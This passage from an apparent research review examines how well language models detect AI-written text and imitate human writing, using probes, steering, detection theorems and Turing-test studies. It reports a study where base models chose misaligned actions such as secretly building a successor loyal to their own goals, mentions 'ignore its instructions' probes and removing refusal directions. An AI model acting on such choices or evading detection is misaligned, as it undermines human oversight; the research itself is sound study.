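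The decline usually came with supervised fine-tuning in models whose developers had released a version from each training stage. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and stayed near zero afterwards. Preference optimization is therefore not the main cause in most of these cases.

### How models use a stated share of AI text

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts in the study an AI had written. By Bayes' rule, this should change the prior odds and leave the evidence from each text alone. A stated share of 20% means odds of 1:4 and a share of 80% means odds of 4:1, so an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by

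ln(0.8 / 0.2) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats

for every text. The table shows how far the models' log-odds actually rose.

| Model | Base | Assistant-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 10.65 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.50 | 10.93 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.41 | 6.25 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 5.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.40 | 3.67 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Ideal judge | 2.77 | 2.77 |

If a text gives no evidence either way, an ideal judge would put the chance of an AI author at 20% under the first statement and 80% under the second. A shift of 0.18 nats centered on 50% would move that estimate only from about 48% to 52%, while a shift of 10.65 nats would move it from 0.5% to 99.5%. The base models' weak response resembles the results of the coin tests, in which base models largely ignored what researchers told them about the coin.

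The sentence mostly moved the threshold, as it should. It changed d' by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. But in the assistant-tuned models, the size of the shift varied considerably from text to text, whereas Bayes' rule requires the same shift for every text. Laubrock speculates that these models treat the stated share less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer.

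Post-training made the models' log-odds more extreme in general, which explains part of the contrast between base and assistant-tuned models. The stated share moved base models' scores by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and assistant-tuned models' scores by 2.0 to 5.3, with the standard deviation measured among texts by the same type of author. The shift also depended on wording. For the assistant-tuned Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats when the sentence named the human share first. All these results come from models answering a question, so they don't measure how stating the share would change what a model writes next.

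### Where in the network the answers go wrong

In Apertus and OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed more than the last step, where the model chooses a word. Researchers can test this with model stitching, which combines the lower layers of a base model with the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, or the reverse. This is possible because the two versions have the same structure. If fine-tuning had changed only the last step, the upper layers would decide the result. In Apertus, the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model, with fine-tuned layers above them, gave a d' of 0.59 on the textbook summaries, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. The reverse combination gave −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline.

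These hybrid results need cautious interpretation because, with judgments this close to chance, a small disturbance can reorder many texts. For example, a hybrid with the first layer of the fine-tuned Apertus and the base model's other layers scored 0.73, better than either original model.

Laubrock used activation patching to find which part of the prompt carries the change, running the same prompt through both versions of a model and copying the activations for some tokens from one version to the other. At layer 16, copying the activations for the text itself had almost no effect. Copying those for the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, raised Apertus from −0.04 to 0.41 and OLMo 2 from −0.50 to 0.04. Below layer 14, the text's activations carried part of the difference in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

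Probes gave similar results. A probe trained on one version of a model worked about as well on the other version's activations for the text, but much less well at the position where the model answers. Many of these probes were already at their maximum d', so only the chats provide a demanding test. On the chats, d' at the text fell by at most 0.16. Post-training seems to have mostly preserved how the model encodes the text and changed how it uses that encoding to answer.

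Steering experiments appear to show the reversal directly. When Laubrock pushed Gemma 3 12B's activations from "human" towards "AI" on the chats, the log-odds of answering "AI" fell by 7.38 nats. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction identifies the concept well but steers the output the opposite way.

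For authorship, though, the steering result adds little. The steering direction is the difference between the average activations for AI and human texts at the position where the model answers. If the answer depends roughly linearly on those activations, shifting them from the human average to the AI average must reproduce the reversed answers already observed.

### Training can repair an answer or reverse it

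Post-training can also improve answers. Laubrock ran the same kind of test on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", using public data. Probes identified the true statements perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d' of −0.88, which is below chance. A probe trained on statements without "not" made the same mistake, which suggests that the model ignored the negation and responded to whether the city and country belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers reached the maximum d' of 4.54.

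The training data may explain the difference. OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations included 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true. A pattern search found no requests to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text, although it could have missed unusual phrasings.

To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of those conversations and, in some versions, added 1,994 authorship judgments of German news articles. The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that more formal articles are AI-written. The table gives the d' of the answers, averaged over three training runs.

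| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Random labels | Stereotyped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same news collection | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.35 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on three of the four collections. The model hadn't just learned to recognize one generator, because Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B wrote the AI articles used in training, while OpenAI models wrote the AI newspaper segments and textbook summaries. On the chats, the same labels made the answers worse than guessing, although a probe could still separate the messages with a d' of 1.32.

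Laubrock then checked whether the model was applying to the chats what it had learned about news. A probe trained on news in the base model, before fine-tuning, scored every chat message. Those scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers that saw only short sequences of words or letters predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. The training had evidently connected the answer to features that the base model already encoded, including where those features were misleading.

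This doesn't explain why ordinary post-training lowers d'. The version with no added judgments used only about 2% of the original conversations and did not reproduce the decline in the official OLMo 2. After supervised fine-tuning, the official model's d' was −0.54 on the newspaper segments and −0.50 on the textbook summaries.

### A news direction that fails on chat messages

Quaremba and colleagues found that probes carried over well between domains, languages and generators, and they describe a shared direction of "machineness" in the activations. But the probes Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments and applied to the chats ranked human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. The median d' was −0.46 across six tests with versions of Gemma, and the Qwen3 results were −0.48 and −0.60.

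German is unlikely to be the cause. Quaremba and colleagues trained probes on social-media posts in other languages, and the probes reached an average AUC of 0.88 on German posts. These posts are probably the closest match to the chats in their benchmarks.

The messages' short length doesn't explain the reversal either, because less text should push d' towards zero, not below it. When Quaremba and colleagues cut research abstracts to 150 characters, roughly the length of 25 German words, their probes still had an AUC of 0.98. The mismatch between long training texts and short test texts could matter more. But the news collection in the training experiment included articles cut to 25 words, and a probe trained on it still separated the chats in the wrong direction, with a d' of −0.44.

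The reversal also occurs without a language model, so the choice of model doesn't seem to matter much. Classifiers that used only short sequences of words or letters from the news articles scored −0.53 and −0.55 on the chats. On balance, the properties that distinguish AI from human news must therefore indicate the opposite in these chat messages.

The remaining possible explanation is a difference in the texts themselves. Quaremba and colleagues tested whether their probes transferred only within one benchmark at a time, but Laubrock's chats and newspaper segments differ in both genre and the prompts used to generate the AI text. Formality alone can't explain the reversal, because the human texts were more formal in both collections.

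The two directions were close to perpendicular rather than opposite, with a cosine of about −0.2. Probes trained on the chats transferred to the newspaper segments with the correct sign, though weakly. A detector trained on English text also ranked AI and human text in the correct order on all three German collections, with an AUC of 0.99 on the textbook summaries but only 0.57 on the chats. A detector trained on broad data may pick up cues that many kinds of AI text share, while a probe trained on 14 newspaper articles mostly learns what sets AI text apart in those articles. The exact size of the reversal is uncertain because there were only 61 human chat messages.

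The reversal also allows a second explanation for the models' wrong answers. A model with a d' below zero may have correctly worked out who wrote the text and then read the result backwards. Or it may have no internal variable for author type and treat the same few properties as signs of AI in every genre, which would make it right about some collections and wrong about others.

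## The gap between writing like a human and spotting machine writing

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed to recognize most of their own chat messages as AI-written, so a model can be better at writing like a person than at spotting machine writing. Which skill is stronger matters to anyone who uses a model to predict how a human author's paper continues, because after a few pages the model is mostly reading its own text. If it recognizes that text as AI-written, it may stop predicting what the human author would write.

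### Whether checking is easier than writing

A judge could not tell a perfect predictor's text from human writing. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the danger with an imperfect predictor depends on whether it is better at spotting machine text than at writing like a human. They expect that it usually will be, because many things are easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. No publicly known method can find the primes in a practical amount of time, but a laptop can instantly check a proposed pair by multiplying them. They concede that the opposite may hold for some problems.

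A model that identified its input with certainty as its own output would have nothing definite to predict, because any continuation it wrote would be correct. Hubinger and colleagues think developers will have to solve this problem anyway, since such a model would be useless. They worry more about a model that attributes the text to another AI, because developers would have less commercial reason to fix that.

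The comparison with factoring works for some parts of a document. A predictor that has to continue "the prime factors are" will almost certainly write the wrong numbers, and the same model could find the mistake by multiplying them. False proofs and broken programs can also reveal that a text is machine-written. But no calculation proves that a person wrote a paragraph about a library closing. A judge can only compare how likely a person and an AI would be to write it.

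Writing like a person and judging authorship require different knowledge. A model needs good estimates of p(text | human) to write like a person, but to judge authorship it needs the likelihood ratio, p(text | human) / p(text | AI). GPT-2 could continue a news story but had little basis for estimating this ratio, while a classifier that can't write a sentence can estimate it from cues such as the word "tapestry".

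Being able to recognize human writing can still help a model imitate it, but the model may have to discard many drafts. Suppose a model could calculate exactly how much more likely a person was than the model to write any given text. It could write many drafts and keep each one with a probability proportional to that ratio, and the drafts it kept would have the statistics of human writing. If human texts of 300 tokens were on average 6 nats more probable for a human author than for the model, it would need at least e⁶, or about 403, drafts for each one it kept. At 600 tokens and the same rate, it would need more than 160,000. This is the best case for applying the factoring analogy to style, because judging one draft takes little computation and producing an acceptable one takes a lot. A predictor that writes one token at a time and never discards a draft gets no benefit from its ability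 to judge.

### A limit that applies to every judge

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on how well any judge, whether a person, a chatbot or a trained detector, can tell AI text from human text. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of possible texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and human text have the same probability distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

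The texts that a judge flags are one such set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false-positive rates gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The best possible judge has an AUC of at least 1/2 + TV/2 and at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. Its AUC is therefore between 0.60 and 0.68 if TV is 0.2, and between 0.90 and 0.98 if TV is 0.8. Catching 90% of AI texts with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

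Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models improved, because the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text would fall. They trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. They also compared text from four sizes of GPT-2 with web text like its training data. To make this feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated TV again fell as the models grew. Grouping tokens can only hide differences, so the true TV is at least as high as these estimates.

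The larger problem with the forecast is that GPT-2 is a base model. It is trained to match web text, so we should expect larger versions to match it better, but post-training optimizes chatbots for a different goal. The theorem also works in reverse, because any judge's results set a minimum for TV. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI texts and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of human ones, so TV in that collection must be roughly 0.97 or higher. After three years of better models, assistants' writing is still not close to the limit.

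### How more text helps the judge

TV also depends on how much text the judge sees. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to the theorem with the example of a social media account suspected of being a bot. One post may reveal almost nothing, but the judge can read hundreds. For n independent texts from the same source, TV is approximately

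1 − exp(−n × I)

where I, the Chernoff information, is above zero unless the two kinds of text have identical statistics. By their formula, the number of texts needed for an AUC of ε is on the order of

(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − ε))

with TV measured on a single text. Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of texts. Ghosal and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but it is only quadratic.

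Suppose AI and human posts differ only in that 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts contain an exclamation mark. TV for one post is 0.1, and the best possible AUC is 0.55. A judge that counts how many of 25 posts from one source contain an exclamation mark has an AUC of about 0.76. With 100 posts it rises to 0.92, and with 300 to 0.99.

The reply is consistent with the theorem, which applies to whatever amount of text the judge sees. Sentences in one essay also provide less evidence than the same number of independent posts, because they share a topic and the author's mood. Chakraborty and colleagues derived a formula for such cases, in which more text is required when the samples depend more on each other.

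The experiments support the general trend, that detection improves with more text, better than they support the exact numbers. OpenAI's trained detectors improved from an AUC of about 0.5 to about 0.9 as passages got longer. In another test, seeing two texts instead of one raised a classifier's AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large, because a second independent text would raise the AUC only to about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. The team built the pairs from a limited set of passages, so the same passage may have appeared in both training and test pairs.

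### Turing tests and models as judges

In a Turing test, people converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators, who were students and online workers, chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then decide which was the person. The 1,023 games they analyzed had a median length of eight messages. They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose the AI as the human.

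| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | – | 23% |

GPT-4.5 fooled its judges, but its conversations were still distinguishable from people's. The judges chose it as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and misinterpreted it. Reversing every verdict would have given 73% accuracy, so by the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues, the total variation distance between GPT-4.5's conversations and people's must have been at least 0.26.

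In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested models as judges. They used 500 transcripts from a 2023 Turing test in which each interrogator had talked to one witness. Half the witnesses were human and half were AIs. The original interrogators were right 64.8% of the time. Reading the transcripts, GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time and GPT-4 36.4%, although both recognized ELIZA as an AI every time.

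A bias towards one answer can't explain this. GPT-4 judged 34.8% of the real people to be human, but 70.9% of the conversations with the most convincing witness, which also ran on GPT-4. Under the usual bell-curve assumption, those two figures give a d' of about −0.9, a reversal as strong as the ones Laubrock found in small models. In this test, the same model could write convincing chat but was worse than chance at telling it from human chat.

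People who only read the transcripts also did badly. In a group of 109 students, accuracy was 48.6%, not significantly different from the models'. The interrogators probably did better partly because they could ask questions. In the 2025 test, they did best when they said something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, which someone reading a transcript cannot do.

An informal tone may have misled the judges. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the students all often cited it as a sign of a human, but a prompt can easily produce it. Many students said they checked for formality at first and later treated excessive slang as a sign of AI. When GPT-4 judged 50 transcripts in a row, with its earlier verdicts still in context, its accuracy rose to 58%. Rathi and colleagues write that this matched the students' accuracy of 58.2%, but elsewhere they give 58.2% as the share of human witnesses whom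 the students judged to be human. With only 50 transcripts, GPT-4's 58% could also be the result of guessing.

A much simpler judge, the curvature method from DetectGPT, did better, classifying 69% of the transcripts correctly with a model of only 125 million parameters. Rathi and colleagues chose its threshold on the same transcripts, so 69% somewhat overstates its accuracy, but the text evidently contained clues that GPT-4 either did not use or used wrongly.

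### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) offers a general hypothesis that would cover GPT-4's failure. People usually have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level, whereas models learn to produce it directly and may understand it less well. If g measures how well someone generates answers to a task t, and u measures understanding, the hypothesis is

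g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Researchers tested the prediction that a person who writes as well as a language model will understand clearly more than the model. On 13 language datasets, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people either write an answer or pick the correct one from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at picking, and on seven, both models did. GPT-4 always picked the right news summary when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

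The researchers suggest that training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps the model do so. They also point out that a language model imitates writing by countless authors, so it may get a document's style right before its details.

Later evidence is mixed. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that among eleven models, those that answered questions better were better at judging answers, though it says this isn't enough to draw a definite conclusion. In *GuessBench* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded at 80% of requests to draw a Minecraft building but identified only 40% of such buildings. The two scores are hard to compare because many different drawings would be accepted for a prompt such as "lighthouse", while a guess has to match that exact word.

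The hypothesis fits authorship poorly. It predicts that people understand more than a model that writes equally well, yet the students were no better than GPT-4 at reading the transcripts. By late 2026 the pattern had reversed. Frontier models spot AI text very well, though they still write in a recognizable style unless someone asks for another. Most people are bad at spotting it, even though they sound human without trying when they write.

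### Why assistants stand out even if they could write differently

Developers train assistants to be helpful, not to match human text. A clear, complete and polite answer scores well in post-training even if no person would have written it, and nothing in that process penalizes a recognizable style. Detecting such an answer therefore shows how the assistant normally writes, not how humanlike its writing could be. For example, a persona prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's success rate in the Turing test.

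Comparisons with base models also show that language models can write like humans before assistant training gives them a recognizable AI style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and assistant-tuned versions of the same models continue human-written openings from essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations about as long as the real ones. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The researchers had filtered the base models' texts for repetition and nonsense, so unfiltered ones might be easier to detect.

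They then tested whether the assistants' style depends on a single direction in their activations. They subtracted a base model's average activation from its assistant's and removed the resulting direction while the assistant wrote. For 8 of 11 assistants, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points, and removing random directions had no such effect. The texts seemed to stay coherent and relevant, so these assistants can still write in ways that Pangram doesn't recognize. For OLMo-3-7B and Tulu-3-8B, the share fell by less than 6 points. A text that passes Pangram may still not read like a person's writing, especially since the team used Pangram to choose which layer's direction to remove.

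Further training can have a similar effect. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people recognized tweets by ordinary assistants 61.2% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned on human tweets, this fell to 53.9%, and the accuracy of trained classifiers fell by nearly 30 points at most. Trained classifiers can still work on short texts, however. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), one distinguished models' social media replies from people's with at least 85% accuracy. Replies by base models were the hardest to identify.

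### Which side is ahead in 2026

The results of Desai and colleagues show that, for documents of about 750 words in the usual assistant style, language models are better at spotting machine writing than at writing like a human. This advantage is recent. In December 2025, *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* still found that changes of tone misled GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In early 2026, models writing chat messages of about 25 words were ahead of the models trying to spot them, such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which missed messages like these. Five-minute conversations lie somewhere in between, but the evidence on them comes from judges of 2023 to 2025. Jones and Bergen published their transcripts, so researchers could test whether a current frontier model does better on them than the people who picked GPT-4.5 as the human. These cases differ in more than length, because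 the models that wrote the short texts were also told to sound like a person in a casual chat.

Unlike all of these, the predictor that worries Hubinger and colleagues would write as a base model, in a style that commercial detectors mostly classify as human. The same base model would also judge the text, without being asked to. Each token should provide little evidence that a machine wrote it, but a long research paper has tens of thousands of tokens, so the evidence could add up. To test whether it does, researchers could have a base model continue human essays, then compare its predictions after 25, 750 and 10,000 words of its own text with its predictions after the same lengths of the real continuations.

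## Whether conditioning on human authorship changes what a model writes

Suppose a researcher puts "A human wrote this essay" above the first page of an essay and has a base model write the rest. The statement works as intended only if the model infers from what it reads whether a human or an AI is writing, this inference affects the words it predicts, and a statement or other context can change the inference. Otherwise, the statement may do nothing or change only the tone.

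Researchers test the first condition with direct questions and probes, and the results are mixed. Frontier assistants usually answer correctly when asked who wrote a text. The small base models that Laubrock questioned often ranked texts the wrong way round, although probes could separate the texts. To test the second condition, researchers change a model's activations or the text it continues, then look at what it writes. To test the third, they change a label or add examples. There is some reason to doubt the third condition, because the answers of Laubrock's base models changed much less than they should have when he told them what share of the texts was AI-written.

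Nobody seems to have published a test that covers all three conditions by telling a base model that a human or an AI is writing and measuring how it continues an ordinary document. Such a test would be cheap. It needs one opening page with two real continuations, h by a person and m by an AI, and the model's probabilities for both under each label:

D = [log p(h | "human") − log p(h | "AI")] − [log p(m | "human") − log p(m | "AI")]

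If the "human" label raises the log-probability of h by 3 nats relative to the "AI" label, and that of m by 1 nat, D is 2. A positive D means that the "human" label raises the log-probability of the human text more than that of the AI text. D resembles SPADE's detection score, but uses plain sentences instead of trained contexts.

### Continuing human and AI openings

A document's opening is also evidence about its author. Xu and colleagues had models continue single opening sentences, some written by humans and some by AI. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero rated the continuations of human-written sentences as slightly more human than the continuations of AI-written ones.

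Bayes' rule predicts a roughly similar, slight effect. With the earlier figures of 0.02 nats per token and one AI text in ten, a 25-token opening provides only half a nat of evidence. The probability of an AI author would be about 15% after a typical AI opening and 6% after a typical human one. But a model that inferred nothing about authors could produce the same result, because stiff prose makes more stiff prose likely. The detectors also already rated the base models' text as almost entirely human, which left little room for improvement. Openings of 300 tokens would be a better test, since an ideal predictor would by then assign a probability near 1 to the correct author type.

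### Strengthening the features of AI text

Researchers can also change the model's activations directly while it writes. Kuznetsov and colleagues did this with the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B that help separate AI text from human text. To find these features, they added up each feature's activity over a text and trained classifiers on the totals. Features from layer 16 worked best. A classifier using them outperformed a classifier using the raw activations and the best earlier detector on the dataset they used. They then selected the features that mattered most to the classifiers, along with those that worked best alone on a particular genre or model.

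To steer the model, they changed the activation x of every token to

x′ = x + λ A d

where d is the feature's direction, A is the highest activation the feature reached in a reference collection, and λ sets the strength. They used values of λ from −4 to 4, where negative values weaken the feature. GPT-4o then compared the outputs and described what had changed:

| What the feature seems to control | When weakened | When strengthened |
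|---|---|---|
| Sentence complexity | Short, choppy sentences | Long sentences with many clauses |
| Assertiveness | Hedges such as "Some scientists believe that" | Speculation stated as proven fact |
| Introductions | Abrupt statements | Long lead-ins before the main point |
| Repetition | Thin explanations | Sentences that circle around one idea |
| Choice of synonyms | The same words over and over | So many synonyms that the text sounds unnatural |

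The repetition feature alone almost perfectly separated human text from text by GPT-3.5 and newer GPT models. Strengthening these features gave Gemma several habits people associate with chatbots.

However, the descriptions are only loosely reliable. GPT-4o described one feature as controlling how academic the tone is, but when that feature was steered at a strength of 4, Gemma continued "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "an international organization that you should contact". The researchers remark that this feature turns every answer into legal advice. Another feature supposedly added background detail, but strengthening it made Gemma write "What a cool guy!" about Neil Armstrong. Steering also changes every token, while in real text these features are active on only a few, so strong steering probably puts the model in a state it rarely reaches when processing ordinary text.

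The experiment is good evidence that some features useful for detecting AI text also affect what a model writes. Steering Llama's authorship claims did not establish this. The experiment is much weaker evidence for an author-type variable, because changing such a variable should alter sentence length, hedging and repetition together, and most of the steered features changed one habit each. Kuznetsov and colleagues also didn't report whether detectors rated the steered text as more AI-like.

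The direction that Anand and colleagues removed from assistants comes closer, because removing it made most of the assistants' text pass the AI-text detector Pangram. But that direction represents the difference between an assistant and its base model, which may have little to do with whether the author is a machine. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that a direction associated with the assistant's character already exists in base models, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants.

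### Imitating an author from five passages

Example texts are a stronger form of conditioning than a single opening sentence. In a 2026 test, the research organization Epoch AI used passages written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote about the same subject from a prompt of a few words, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 texts of each kind. The table shows the share that each detector failed to flag as AI-written.

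| Detector | Plain prompt | Imitation | Imitated blogs | Imitated fiction | Imitated science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 1% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 0% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

On average, the detectors missed 38 of the 297 imitations, or about 13%, and one of the 297 texts from plain prompts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific texts. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, and counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%.

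The examples clearly changed what the models wrote, but a detector could still recognize most of the imitations as AI writing. The test also can't show whether a model was predicting text by the blogger or by an AI imitating the blogger, because the two would read nearly the same. The prompt stated, correctly, that it was an AI. The difference is crucial for Hubinger and colleagues because an AI that imitates a careful researcher's prose could still have bad intentions, and a detector that looks for surface marks would miss them.

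### Whether only the style changes

A prompt can make text seem human without mentioning a human author. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a description game with a partner and later said whether they thought the partner was human. When the partner was GPT-5 with its default prompt, 12% thought so. This rose to 59% when the prompt also told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. For real people, the figure was 84%. These instructions concern only style, so text can seem more human without a change in the inferred author.

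Asking a model to sound human also changes what it writes. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) had people and a language model write about relationships, with or without instructions to sound human. More than 800 other people then judged whether a person or the model had written the texts. The instructions made the model's texts more convincing as human writing but had no such effect on people's texts. The model must therefore have had some information about how human writing differs from its usual output, which fits the researchers' view that it has an implicit representation of humanness. But it could use that information to imitate a human while still, in effect, writing as an AI.

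A simulated person's actions are better evidence than their style of whether a model has taken on a human role. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had models play the human user in a conversation with an assistant. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks for the answer. The model then writes the user's next message. Someone who wanted to know the answer would be unlikely to supply it, so a model that does has probably kept an assistant's goal while adopting a user's style. Models fine-tuned on real users' messages stayed in the role better than assistants that were only told to play a user.

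Prompting had limited effects on style as well. Even with instructions to be brief, spread its request over several messages and make occasional typos, GPT-4o scored 74% on a measure of how varied the opening messages were, compared with 94% for real users and 95% for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning also worked better on a base model than on an assistant. The objection therefore seems largely right for assistants told to play a human, though the role in this study was "user", which is narrower than "human author".

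*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that a base model readily takes on a personality that fits the context, and that post-training removes this flexibility. It describes long narrative backstories as a way to keep a model to roughly one person. This agrees with the Bayesian picture, in which pages of detail provide more evidence than a one-line label.

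Testing whether a label changes more than a base model's style would require a passage where a human and an AI would write different content. For instance, the passage could be a diary entry whose writer multiplies 38,417 by 5,209 in her head. A model predicting an ordinary person should usually continue with something like "about 200 million". If it gave the exact answer, 200,114,153, in a chatty sentence, the label would probably have changed only its style.

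### Labels that name a human or an AI

A predictor can draw different inferences from the same label, depending on what other information it has. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a predictor is given the news that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he had gone home to his family, but if it also had the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake instead. The label "A human wrote this" could similarly suggest an ordinary writer, or a website that has reasons to reassure its readers.

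Author labels strongly affect how assistants judge writing. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 13 models which of two passages better matched a given style. In each pair, one passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% with the labels swapped. The difference of 34.3 percentage points between correct and swapped labels was 2.5 times as large as the difference among 556 people. Replacing the original labels with just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" gave much the same result.

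The models evidently associate labels of human or AI authorship with quality, perhaps because they have learned that people look down on AI writing. But a label can lower a model's rating of a passage without affecting how the model would continue it.

Labels can also make a model's choices depend on what it has read about AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter base models on data that differed mainly in its content about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation, and had it choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

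| Training data | Questions with related added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training data. The differences are in decisions, so style alone can't explain them. They support the worry that a model that infers a text was written by an AI will continue it with what it predicts an AI would do.

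However, the comparison changes the training data but not the label, so the documents about well-behaved AIs may have taught the model to prefer good actions whoever takes them. Asking the same questions about a human employee would help test this. If the preference depends on the label, the added documents should change the answers about an AI much more than those about a human.

### Base models that answer as assistants

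A predictor could also take on an assistant's voice without anyone intending it. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, each formatted as a chat. The models refused 48% on average, while their chat-tuned versions refused 90%. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing a single direction from the activations almost eliminated refusals, so post-training apparently strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

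Chatbot text in the training data can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests, though in short, blunt statements unlike those of its chat-tuned version. Many of the newer models' refusals did sound like a chatbot's. Commenters pointed out that developers now sometimes include synthetic text and examples of instructions in a base model's training data. Recent "base models" may therefore be more inclined to write like an assistant than a model trained only on web pages.

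A comment below the essay reports the closest thing to a direct test of how an AI label affects a base model's writing. Pythia 12B, which was trained on a text collection from 2020, before ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only marked the turns "User" and "Assistant". It refused 100% when two sentences were added at the start of the prompt, the first describing a chat with "an artificial intelligence assistant". But the second sentence described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, so a fair comparison would describe a human in the same words. Many of the refusals were also statements that the model didn't understand or wasn't capable.

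Some models also give another chatbot's name. The informal survey *some models don't identify with their official name* found that 36 of 102 models identified themselves as a different model on at least one prompt. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Another online essay, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, describes a test in which Kimi K3 was given the start of an assistant's reply and produced dated version names of Claude models. Claude models never call themselves by such names, so K3 probably learned them from text that listed the models' technical names, not only from Claude's accounts of itself.

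All these prompts address the model as an assistant or ask who it is. There seems to be no published count of how often a recent base model starts writing like an assistant partway through an ordinary essay.

### Labels the model has seen in training

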